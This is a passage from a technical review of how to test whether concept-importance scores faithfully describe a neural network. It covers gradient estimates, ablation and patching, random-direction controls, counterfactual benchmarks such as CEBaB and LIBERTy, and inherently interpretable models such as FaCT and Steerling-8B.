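2. Compute gradient times activation for both on the same texts. Include the error term, so that g receives the true activation both times and the difference in reconstruction doesn't change ∇g.
3. Choose the result that would count as evidence for the scores, such as how well they help a reader predict the network's output, and compute it for both SAEs.
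4. Repeat with new random directions and see how often the random SAE does at least as well as the trained one.

The sum of the scores would be useless in step 3, because the error term makes the sum the same for every dictionary with the same d.

The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing a concept's direction with removing 10 random directions, for 472 pairs of a concept and a language model. The concept's direction had a larger effect than all ten random ones in every pair, but ten draws can't give a single pair a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. For a whole SAE, that takes a lot of computing time. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' fits took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 19 would take about nine and a half days.

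Randomising g takes much less work because nothing has to be refitted. The analyst keeps h, the concept model and all the labels, replaces the weights of g with random ones of the same mean and variance, and computes the scores again. If the ranking of concepts stays much the same, it depends mainly on the concept activations and the dictionary rather than on g's learned weights.

Multiplying by the concept activation makes this a real possibility. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and activations of 10 and 1. If the gradient points in a random direction, the concept with the larger activation gets the larger absolute score about 94% of the time, so we can learn little about the trained network from its rank. The score may still be correct, since removing a strongly active concept can have a large effect in a random network too.

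A ranking that does change with g has passed only a minimal test. Dictionary B would pass it despite B2's misleading label.

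## Changing concepts inside the network to test their scores

A concept score implies how the output would change if the concept were weaker, stronger or absent. An analyst can test this prediction by changing the concept in the activation, running g on the result and comparing the new output with the old one.

### Ways to change a concept

Li and colleagues define two such changes for any function c(a) that returns a concept's strength in an activation. A small addition moves the activation a tiny distance ε in the direction that raises c most. Ablation replaces the activation with the nearest one at which c is zero. If c is linear, with c(a) = v · a, the new activation a′ is

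addition: a′ = a + εv, with ε close to 0

ablation: a′ = a − (v · a / v · v) v

They then average the difference between g(a) and g(a′) over many activations. The difference can be the change in the network's loss, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, or the change in the logit of either the predicted class or the true class. Combining the two ways of changing the activation with these four differences gives eight measures, but they drop addition with KL divergence because it takes too long to compute.

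Researchers who work with a dictionary usually ablate a concept by setting its concept activation to zero and leaving everything else alone, including the error term r:

a′ = a − zₖDₖ

The dictionary version moves the activation along Dₖ, the direction that the decoder adds, whereas the formula of Li and colleagues moves it along v, the direction that detects the concept.

Deletion and insertion curves extend ablation to a whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes concepts one at a time, from the highest score down, and records the output after each removal. An insertion curve starts from a vector of zeros and adds the concepts back. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 1 to a logit of 9. Removing them in that order gives outputs of 9, 4, 1 and 0, with an average of 3.5, while the reverse order gives 9, 8, 5 and 0, with an average of 5.5. A lower average is better for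 deletion and a higher one for insertion. The curves reflect the order of the scores but not their sizes, so scores of 500, 3 and 1 would give the same curves as the correct ones. The results also depend on the number of concepts in the dictionary. Bhusal and colleagues found that both measures improved sharply on ImageNet and COCO between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off, so a comparison of two methods should use the same number of concepts.

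The last kind of intervention swaps values between two inputs, as RAVEL does with Paris and Tokyo. If concept k has the activation zₖ for the first input and zₖ′ for the second, the exact effect of the swap and its gradient estimate are

exact: g(a + (zₖ′ − zₖ)Dₖ) − g(a)

estimate: (zₖ′ − zₖ) × (Dₖ · ∇g(a))

Researchers call the exact version activation patching and the estimate attribution patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt, while attribution patching gets all the estimates for a prompt from one backward pass (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026). For 1,000 texts with 50 active concepts each, that means 50,000 runs instead of 1,000 backward passes.

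### Testing the measures

Li and colleagues also tested whether their measures can be trusted, using methods that psychologists developed for questionnaires. They took 100 neurons and 100 SAE concepts from the middle layer of Pythia-70M and computed each measure on ten batches of 256 sentences.

A reliable measure should give the same concept a similar value every time. Repeating the computation on the same data is an easy test for measures without a random component, and the faithfulness measures passed it. A harder test is whether the values agree across different batches, for which Li and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha:

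α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − Σσⱼ²/σ²)

Here J is the number of batches, σⱼ² is the variance of the concepts' values in batch j, and σ² is the variance of their totals over all batches. If the same concepts have high values in every batch, α is close to 1. Only one faithfulness measure, the change in loss after a small addition, fell below the customary minimum of 0.9.

Li and colleagues suspect that training causes this failure. This is plausible because adding εv to every activation has the same effect as changing a constant that the layer adds, and training has already adjusted such constants until small changes barely affect the average loss. The true value is therefore close to zero for every concept, and the measured value is mostly noise.

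Validity is harder to test because the correct faithfulness values are unknown. Li and colleagues could only check whether the faithfulness measures correlate with one another and not with measures of something else. Kendall's rank correlation between the faithfulness measures averaged about 0.5, which means that two measures put about three quarters of concept pairs in the same order on average. Their correlation with readability (how easily people can understand a concept) was between 0.0 and 0.3. Measures that used the same type of change or the same type of output difference correlated more strongly than the rest, so the choice of measure partly determines the result.

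All seven measures also give a high value to any concept with a large effect, but the size of the effect is a property of the concept, not of its importance score. A concept with no effect would come last even if it had a perfectly accurate score of zero. To test a score, the analyst has to compare it with the measured effect.

### Why a gradient can misjudge full removal

For a change δ in the activation, the change in the output is

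g(a + δ) − g(a) = ∇g(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. For an ablation, δ is −zₖDₖ and the first term is gradient times activation with a minus sign. The other terms are negligible for a small step but may not be for a full removal. Suppose the output is z² and z is 2. The gradient is 4, so gradient times activation is 8, but removing the concept lowers the output by only 4. Reducing z from 2 to 1.9 lowers it by 0.39, very close to the predicted 0.4.

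Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this error for neurons and for attention heads, which move information between tokens. Most of the error came from the second-order term. The curvature responsible was in the rest of the network and was almost uncorrelated with the shape of the neuron's own response (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. A linear decoder therefore does little to reduce this error in concept gradients, because the curvature that matters is in g.

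Zhang and Wang suggest a way to spot unreliable gradients without an intervention, which is to divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. The gradient is probably reliable when this ratio is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when it is near 1. The ratio is 0.5 in the z² example. Calculating it takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, so they recommend estimating all effects with plain gradients and then correcting only those with a high ratio.

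Averaging the gradient along the path from a to a + δ, as integrated gradients does, removes the error if the steps are small enough. For z², the gradient averages 2 between z = 0 and z = 2, and multiplying that by the change in z, which is also 2, gives the correct answer of 4. Zhang and Wang split the path into K steps and include the second-order term in each. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K², and on Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

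However, the path has to change only the concept being tested. Integrated gradients usually moves all the concepts from the baseline together, which measures something else. In the earlier example, where the output is min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both concepts are at 1, the joint path gives each concept a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the output of 1. But ablating either concept alone has no effect, so an analyst who used single ablations to judge the joint scores would wrongly reject them.

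### How well gradients predict ablation in practice

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the most detailed comparison for SAE concepts in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They tested four language models, with one SAE each, on tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. They set one concept at a time to zero at every token except the first, kept the SAE's error term, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The table compares that change with gradient times activation for the same prompt. The last column gives the error of a linear regression that predicts the output from the concept's strength at the last token. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

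| Language model | Gradient has the right sign | Correlation with ablation | Average error, gradient | Average error, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient nearly always predicts the sign of an ablation's effect correctly (the percentages exclude ablations with no effect). Its predictions of the effect's size are excellent in two models and only moderately good in the two Gemma models. The Llama result is based on only 23 concept-task pairs.

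Guo and colleagues also steered the models with pushes of increasing size. For small pushes, the typical ratio of measured to predicted effects was 1.00. When the push was as large as the concept's highest natural activation, the prediction was off by more than half for 4–24% of the selected concepts, depending on the model. At five times that size, the share was 65–74%. Larger pushes also made the gradient's rankings less accurate. Across 28 combinations of a model and a task, the gradient correctly identified the concept with the largest effect in all 28 for small pushes, in 16 at the highest natural activation and in 5 at five times that level. Guessing would have found it in about three.

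Other recent measurements are mostly favourable. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of SAE concepts in Pythia-410M, in which the size of the effect correlated at 0.987 with the size of the gradient estimate. The strength of the concept activation alone correlated at 0.896 with how far the whole output distribution moved. The high correlation is therefore partly due to strongly active concepts having large effects, and a gradient score should at least beat activation strength alone. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a correlation between gradient estimates and exact patching of 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5%, which is reassuring for analysts who look only at the highest scores.

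But good agreement in one network does not guarantee it in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared exact patching effects with gradient estimates in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, in the other. The patched components were not SAE concepts, but the gradient estimate works the same way. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components caused 80% of the error and that components tended to repeat their errors on new prompts, so a few exact measurements can correct many estimates.

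The least favourable result comes from Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a small neural network to tell positive from negative film reviews using SAE concepts from GPT-2, and scored 116 concepts with gradient times activation (measured from the average activation), integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The three methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42–0.80. They then steered GPT-2 with each concept and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The size of a score correlated with the size of the effect at only 0.20–0.28, and the scores did not predict the effect's direction.

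However, the scores explain the small network, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. The small network may use a concept that the rest of GPT-2 does not use, in which case both the score and the measured effect are correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against gradient scores, but it shows that agreement between several scoring methods cannot replace an intervention.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that including inactive concepts can inflate the correlation in such comparisons. For individual reviews, SHAP scores from a linear classifier correlated with ablation effects at 0.41 when inactive concepts were included and at 0.20 when they weren't. Setting an inactive concept to zero changes nothing, so any method that gives inactive concepts small scores will match their ablation effects. If an SAE has 10,000 concepts and only 50 are active, the analyst should compute the correlation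 over those 50.

### When zero does not mean absent

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests, and one of their two reasons is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. The replacement value has to remove the concept completely without disturbing any other, and zero is not guaranteed to do either. Earlier studies are hardly comparable because they deleted concepts in different ways. They painted the concept's pixels grey, filled them in to match the surroundings, set some of the network's weights to zero, or set the concept activation to zero.

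The objection matters less for an SAE, where most concepts are normally at zero, than for a CAV, where zero has no special meaning. Suppose v · a averages 5 for images with stripes and 3 for images without, and the classifier's boundary is at 4. Ablation with the formula above reduces v · a to 0, far below the average for unstriped images. Setting it to 3 would be more sensible.

Guo and colleagues try a similar remedy for SAEs, replacing each concept activation with its average over the task's texts. If a concept is rarely active, its average is slightly above zero, so a replacement meant to remove the concept adds a little of it to every text that lacked it. Taking the value from a matching input without the concept avoids this problem, if the analyst can find one.

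Zeroing a concept, even correctly, removes only one direction. If several SAE concepts respond to negation, the network can still detect negation after one of them is ablated. An ablation that has no effect therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use negation.

### Activations the network never sees

Kumar and Ahuja's other reason is that a changed activation may be unlike any that h produces. Because g was trained only on activations from h, its output on others may be arbitrary. They cite work on methods that score a model's input features, in which researchers hid the model's dependence on undesirable features from the explanation by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

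Suppose that a₂ is 0.8 times a₁ for every real input. A network that computes 2a₁ and one that computes 2.5a₂ then give the same output for every real input. For example, both return 2 for the activation (1, 0.8). If the analyst sets a₂ to zero, the first network still returns 2, but the second returns 0. The test result therefore depends entirely on how the networks respond to an activation that no real input produces.

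Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which real activations never vary, two networks can agree on all real inputs even though the intervention has an arbitrary effect in one of them. They aim to show that correlations in natural data cannot reveal what an intervention would do. The same proof covers gradients, since the gradient along such a direction can also take any value. The objection to ablation therefore applies to concept gradients too, so giving up ablation would not protect the scores.

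Another reply is that the two networks in the example compute different things, and a test of faithfulness should tell them apart because faithfulness concerns the computation. The reply is convincing for small changes but less so for large ones, which may push g into a region where it responds erratically.

Kumar and Ahuja's own alternative, SURF, doesn't change the activation and so avoids the problem. But SURF works only at the final layer, where g is linear and treats unusual activations like any others. The objection is serious at earlier layers, where SURF isn't available. It therefore seems a better reason for choosing interventions carefully than for abandoning them. An analyst can increase a push gradually and note where the effect stops growing in proportion, or use values from real inputs, although their combination may still be new to the network. (Training the network to tolerate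 interventions also helps, but an analyst usually has to explain a network that already exists.)

### Compensation by other concepts

Ablation can understate a concept's contribution if something else in the network compensates for its removal, as in the example with the output min(1, z₁ + z₂). Ablating concepts in groups can address this, but there are many groups to test, since 50 active concepts already form 1,225 pairs.

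Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report possible compensation in models that describe images. They compute a vector for an object such as a cat by averaging the difference in activation between images with the object and edited copies without it. When they subtracted the vector while the model described an image, the model mentioned the object much less often, yet the logit of the object's name rose by about 14 to 18 in the deeper layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model draws on the image again to recover the missing information, but they infer this from the outputs and did not observe the mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the subtraction raised the logits of other words even more. Because a word's probability depends on its logit relative to the others, this would fit with the model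 naming the object less often.

### Random directions of equal length

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a network's output, so the change may have nothing to do with the concept. When Deng and colleagues added their vectors in the last layers at five times the natural size, the models named the concept less often than at the natural size, and the text probably became repetitive.

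The usual control replaces the vector zₖDₖ with a random one of the same length, repeats this many times and compares the effects. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the random vectors should vary in the same way, as in the frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues. Otherwise most of them will point in directions that hardly affect the network, and the control will be too easy to pass.

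Other SAE concepts can also serve as a control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts that are active both when a language model answers a question directly and when it first writes out its reasoning. Ablating these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer. Ablating the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the length of the removed vector, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the drop. However, ablating the most strongly active concepts, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones, so the experiment doesn't show that being shared matters beyond being strongly active.

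The length of a removed vector is a poor guide to the effect of removing it in individual cases too. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. When Guo and colleagues removed the concept with the strongest statistical link to the task, the probability rose to 35.3%. Removing the concept ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the removed vector was a quarter as long. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it serves as an illustration rather than additional evidence.

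### Comparing an artificial change with a real one

Instead of asking whether an effect is larger than chance, one can ask whether it has the right size. Deng and colleagues do this with a faithfulness ratio:

ratio = (logit change from adding the vector) / (logit change from the real concept)

The ratio compares two changes in the logit of the concept's name, both measured from an image without the concept. The numerator is the change from adding the vector to the model's activation, and the denominator is the change from showing the model a matching image that contains the concept. For the concept "cat", a ratio of 1 means that adding the vector changes the logit as much as showing a cat does. Across six models and four kinds of concept, the ratio ranged from 0.78 for abstract concepts such as justice to 0.98 for objects.

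These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. If g were linear and both parts of the ratio used the same image pairs, the ratio would be exactly 1 whatever the images showed. For example, if every cat sat on a sofa that was missing from the other image in the pair, a vector for "cat and sofa" would get a perfect ratio. A ratio near 1 shows that g responds almost linearly to the vector and that the chosen activation contains most of the relevant difference, but not that the vector represents only the cat.

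The comparison would be more informative for a direction from a dictionary. Such a direction isn't an average of these differences, so its construction doesn't push its ratio towards 1.

### The direction and its name

All the tests that move an activation along a dictionary direction are limited because they use the same direction as the score. In the network with output 2a₁, ablating B2 lowers the output by exactly its score of 1.2. A small addition and averaging along the path also confirm the score. Comparing with random directions wouldn't reveal a problem either. If the activation had another 766 coordinates that the network ignored, a random push of the same length would typically change the output by only about 0.07.

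But an analyst would name B2 after a₂, and changing a₂ alone, from 0.8 to 0, leaves the output at 2.

Li and colleagues' ablation formula gives B2 an effect of 0, whereas the dictionary version gives 1.2. B2's activation is 1.25a₂, so the nearest activation without B2 is (1, 0) and the output stays the same. Running both procedures is an easy way to find concepts whose label may not fit their score. A disagreement doesn't show which procedure is at fault, because the direction that detects a concept best can be the wrong one for measuring its effect, as in Pahde and colleagues' distractor example.

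A concept needs this check even if its label is convincing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They measured how well each SAE's descriptions predicted when its concepts were active, and how well those concepts steered the model's text. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30, so in roughly a third of SAE pairs, the one with the better descriptions was worse for steering. The correlation disappeared when they used only the concepts that changed the model's predictions most.

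Comparing real inputs does reveal the problem with B2. The activations (1, 0.8) and (1, 0) differ only in a₂, and the network returns 2 for both. In dictionary B, the first has concept activations of 0.4 and 1, and the second has 1 and 0. Removing a₂ therefore lowers B2 to zero but also raises B1 by 0.6, which keeps the output the same. Ablating B2 while holding B1 fixed is a different change. An intervention through the concept model thus tests the effect of a direction, not whether its name is accurate. To test the name, the analyst needs inputs that differ only in the named property.

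## Tests on networks whose use of concepts is known

A concept score would be simple to check if the network's true use of each concept were known. It is not known for ordinary networks, so researchers have to construct cases where it is. They can plant a dependence in the training data, collect pairs of inputs that differ in one property, or build a network whose output is a sum of concept contributions.

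### Captions written into photographs

Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers so that networks could learn to depend on them. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level p, the probability that a random word such as "rabbit" replaces the correct caption. At p = 0, a network can classify every training image from its caption alone, while at p = 1 the caption is useless and the network has to use the rest of the image.

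A network may not use a caption even when it is always right, so the networks were tested on photographs without captions to find out what each one used. Accuracy on cabs stayed high at every noise level, so these networks had learned to recognise cabs from the picture even when the caption was always right. Accuracy on cucumbers rose with the noise level, which suggests that networks trained with noisier captions relied less on the caption and more on the picture.

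The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, the picture concept's score was high in all four networks, and for cucumbers it rose with the noise level. The picture CAV came from photographs of the class, and the caption CAV came from captioned images with all the other pixels shuffled.

Pixel heatmaps of the same networks were much less helpful to people. Fifty participants viewed heatmaps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise and rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However, this part of the experiment tests how people read heatmaps, which could be accurate and still mislead them, while the TCAV scores were compared directly with the answer key.

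The ground truth in these tests is also only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can use the picture when it has nothing else, but the same network might follow the caption whenever there is one. Captions are also easy concepts to find, because they occupy their own part of the image and have nothing in common with the picture above them. In contrast, an animal's stripes overlap with its outline and often occur with grass. The timestamps that Pahde and colleagues planted in medical images are as conspicuous as captions. A method that fails on planted concepts is probably unreliable, but one that passes may still fail on natural concepts.

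### Reviews rewritten by people

Tests on natural concepts need pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed to positive, negative or unmentioned and everything else stayed the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

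For a review x and its rewritten version x′, the true effect of the change on the network is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where f returns a probability for each star rating. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing x′, and its error is the average distance between the estimate and the effect. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. One compares only the directions of the two vectors, one only their lengths, and one both. Since the network reads two ordinary texts, the test avoids the objection that interventions create activations the network never sees.

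The effect being estimated is a concept's effect on the network's predictions, which can differ from its effect on people's ratings. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT by 1.42. For food, the two increases were much closer, at 1.84 and 1.90. A method that estimated 0.98 for service would therefore be wrong about BERT, even though it matched the change in people's ratings.

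Most of the explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the same aspect labels as x′ and uses the network's output for that review instead. The procedure that Elazar and colleagues used to delete grammatical properties tied with the baseline on direction.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage, though. The adapted version's estimate for each star rating is v · ∇g(a), which doesn't depend on the concept's new value, so the estimate is the same whether the food goes from positive to negative or from positive to unmentioned. The length of v is also arbitrary, so the estimate isn't in units of probability. An analyst with a concept model could do better by multiplying the concept gradient by the typical difference in concept activation between reviews with good and bad food.

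The rewritten reviews can also be flawed. In 99% of cases, most labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value, but the labels cover only four aspects, so other changes can be missed. One pair is supposed to differ only in ambiance, which is negative in the first version and unmentioned in the second. But the writers "hated" their afternoon at the restaurant in the first and "loved" it in the second, and the overall rating goes from one star to five. The network's response to this pair can be measured exactly, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to ambiance.

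### Texts generated from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor to these reviews, uses texts written by GPT-4o instead of human edits. The researchers write equations that determine each concept's value from other concepts and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from the values, following a template and the background of a made-up author. To make the second text of a pair, they change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write again with the same noise, template and author. They did this for interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts on a medical forum and personal statements by job applicants. The texts average over 300 words, and each set of equations has at least eight concepts.

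The table shows results for the medical posts, where a method had to estimate how the predicted disease depends on symptoms. The error is the average of the three distances used in CEBaB. Toker and colleagues also measure order-faithfulness, how often a method puts the effects of two changes in the right order. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar real text, using an encoder trained on the same task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
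| Find a real text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. It is the only method in the table that intervenes on the explained network's activations, and it ranks concepts no better than chance. A combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV also did poorly at ranking concepts for a whole dataset. In both examples that Toker and colleagues show, only one of its top three concepts was among the true top three, which is about as good as picking three of the eight concepts at random.

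The best method's success may depend partly on its similarity to the explained network. Its error, averaged over the three datasets, was 0.16 when the explained network was DeBERTa and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. DeBERTa is a relative of BERT and was trained on the same task as the method's own encoder.

On the human-written reviews, having a language model rewrite the text worked better than searching for similar texts, but here searching works better. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps when methods are scored against human edits. If so, rewriting did better earlier partly because the model edited reviews the way people do, and a method's rank depends on who wrote the counterfactual texts.

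These pairs also differ in more than one concept by design. In the equations for job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those as well. A concept gradient holds all other concepts fixed. If a network responds to education but not to gender, the correct gradient for gender is zero, yet the answer key may contain a substantial effect. To test a concept gradient fairly, an analyst would have to generate pairs in which the dependent concepts keep their old values, and GPT-4o might still make changes it wasn't asked to make.

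### Image networks with exact contributions

The third way to know how a network uses concepts is to make the concept model part of the network. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into a trained image classifier, runs the rest of the network on the reconstruction â, and discards the reconstruction error r. The explanation can't miss anything in r because the modified network doesn't use it, and a poor reconstruction lowers the network's accuracy instead.

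This alone would not make the contributions add up, because the later layers are normally nonlinear and contain constants. The classifier is therefore a B-cos network, whose units have no constants and compute

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where w is a weight vector of length 1, x is the unit's input, and B is a fixed number above 1. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies x by the weights w × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1). Each layer thus acts as a matrix that depends on the input, and several layers together act as the product of their matrices. With a linear decoder in front of them, each logit is

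y = Σ mₖ(z) zₖ

where mₖ(z) is the weight that concept k receives for this input. The contribution of concept k is mₖ(z)zₖ, and the contributions add up to the logit exactly, whichever layer the SAE is in.

Adding the SAE to a B-cos network lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% at the layers and in the architectures tested. This figure excludes any loss from replacing an ordinary network with a B-cos one. Because all classes share the same concepts, the contributions can also explain mistakes. When the network misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits of both classes.

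Concept contributions can sum exactly to a unit's output without showing what would happen if a concept were missing. Suppose a unit has B = 2 and w = (1, 0), and receives two concept activations, 3 and 4. Then w · x is 3, the cosine is 0.6, and the output is 1.8. The weights for this input are (0.6, 0), so the contributions are 1.8 and 0. Removing the second concept raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so its true effect is −1.2, although its contribution is 0. Gradient times activation gives about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8, and the second score is close to the true effect. Two sets of scores can therefore both sum to the output but differ on whether a concept matters.

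Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their concept contributions with deletion curves on eight images from each of 50 classes. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of gradient alone or of importance in CRAFT's sensitivity analysis. They didn't test gradient times activation, and because there were thousands of concepts, they had to run the sensitivity analysis with far fewer samples than CRAFT uses. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. The concepts responsible were active in every image and probably represent the average activation. Ranking by contribution still worked best when these concepts were exempt from deletion.

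An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that a concept's name is correct. The SAE learns only to reconstruct the activations of a fixed network, so it could learn a dictionary like B, in which the highest-scoring concept would get a misleading name. In a survey, 38 people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the network's own channels, but some concepts got low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful contributions don't guarantee interpretable concepts.

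### A language model trained with named concepts

One remedy is to choose the names before training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model designed around a list of about 33,700 named concepts. They used an automatic annotator to mark which concepts occur in each passage of the training text, and trained the model to activate those concepts when it processes the passage. A second, larger set of unnamed concepts is meant to capture what the named ones don't cover.

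The concepts sit between the last layer and the linear step that computes the logits. In the notation used so far, the model splits its final activation into three parts:

a = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its concept's activation, u is the same sum for the unnamed concepts, and r is the remainder. If w is the weight vector of an output token, the token's logit is k · w + u · w + r · w. A concept with activation zₖ and direction Dₖ contributes zₖ(Dₖ · w) to the logit, which is gradient times activation for a linear output.

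The sum is exact for any set of concepts, as with the error term of Marks and colleagues, so what matters is how little is left in r. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop parts of r during training so that the model learns not to depend on it, and they measure the share of each logit that comes from the concepts. However, that share includes the unnamed concepts, so a model could score highly even if readers understood little of its output.

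Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That gap reflects both the use of concepts and the smaller amount of training. In matched training runs with and without the concepts, at budgets spanning three orders of magnitude, the concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

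#### Faithfulness as a property of training

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a chosen family of interventions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out:

|Δy − Δŷ| ≤ ξ

where Δy is the measured change in the logit, Δŷ is the change that the scores imply, and ξ is a tolerance. The second, validity, requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model met in training. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with a mask is valid. Changing a concept activation is valid if the new value stays within the range observed for that concept. Training also prepares the model for such changes by sometimes replacing its own concept activations with the correct labels.

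The validity condition addresses Kumar and Ahuja's worry that g may behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar activations. It is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because it makes faithfulness depend on how the model was trained as well as on what it computes. Few interventions on ordinary networks would meet it, even where the scores predict their effects perfectly, as they do for a network that computes 2a₁. The condition can also be too lenient, because each concept activation may be within its usual range while the combination is new. This could happen if someone switches off "France" in a passage about Paris and leaves every related concept active.

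Both conditions can hold even when a concept's name is misleading. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score can correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sport. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires, among other things, that each name accurately describe its concept and that the concepts account for a minimum share of the output.

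Their evidence for the names comes from people who saw only the words most typical of the passages with a given label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. In a second round, raters scored how well the names of 34 concepts fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. This supports the list of concepts, but the words came from the annotated text and not from Steerling-8B, so the study can't detect a leak like the one in the sports example. Pairs of sports reports that differ only in the athletes' gender could reveal such a leak. If the activation of "sports" changed between them, the concept would contain more than its name indicates.
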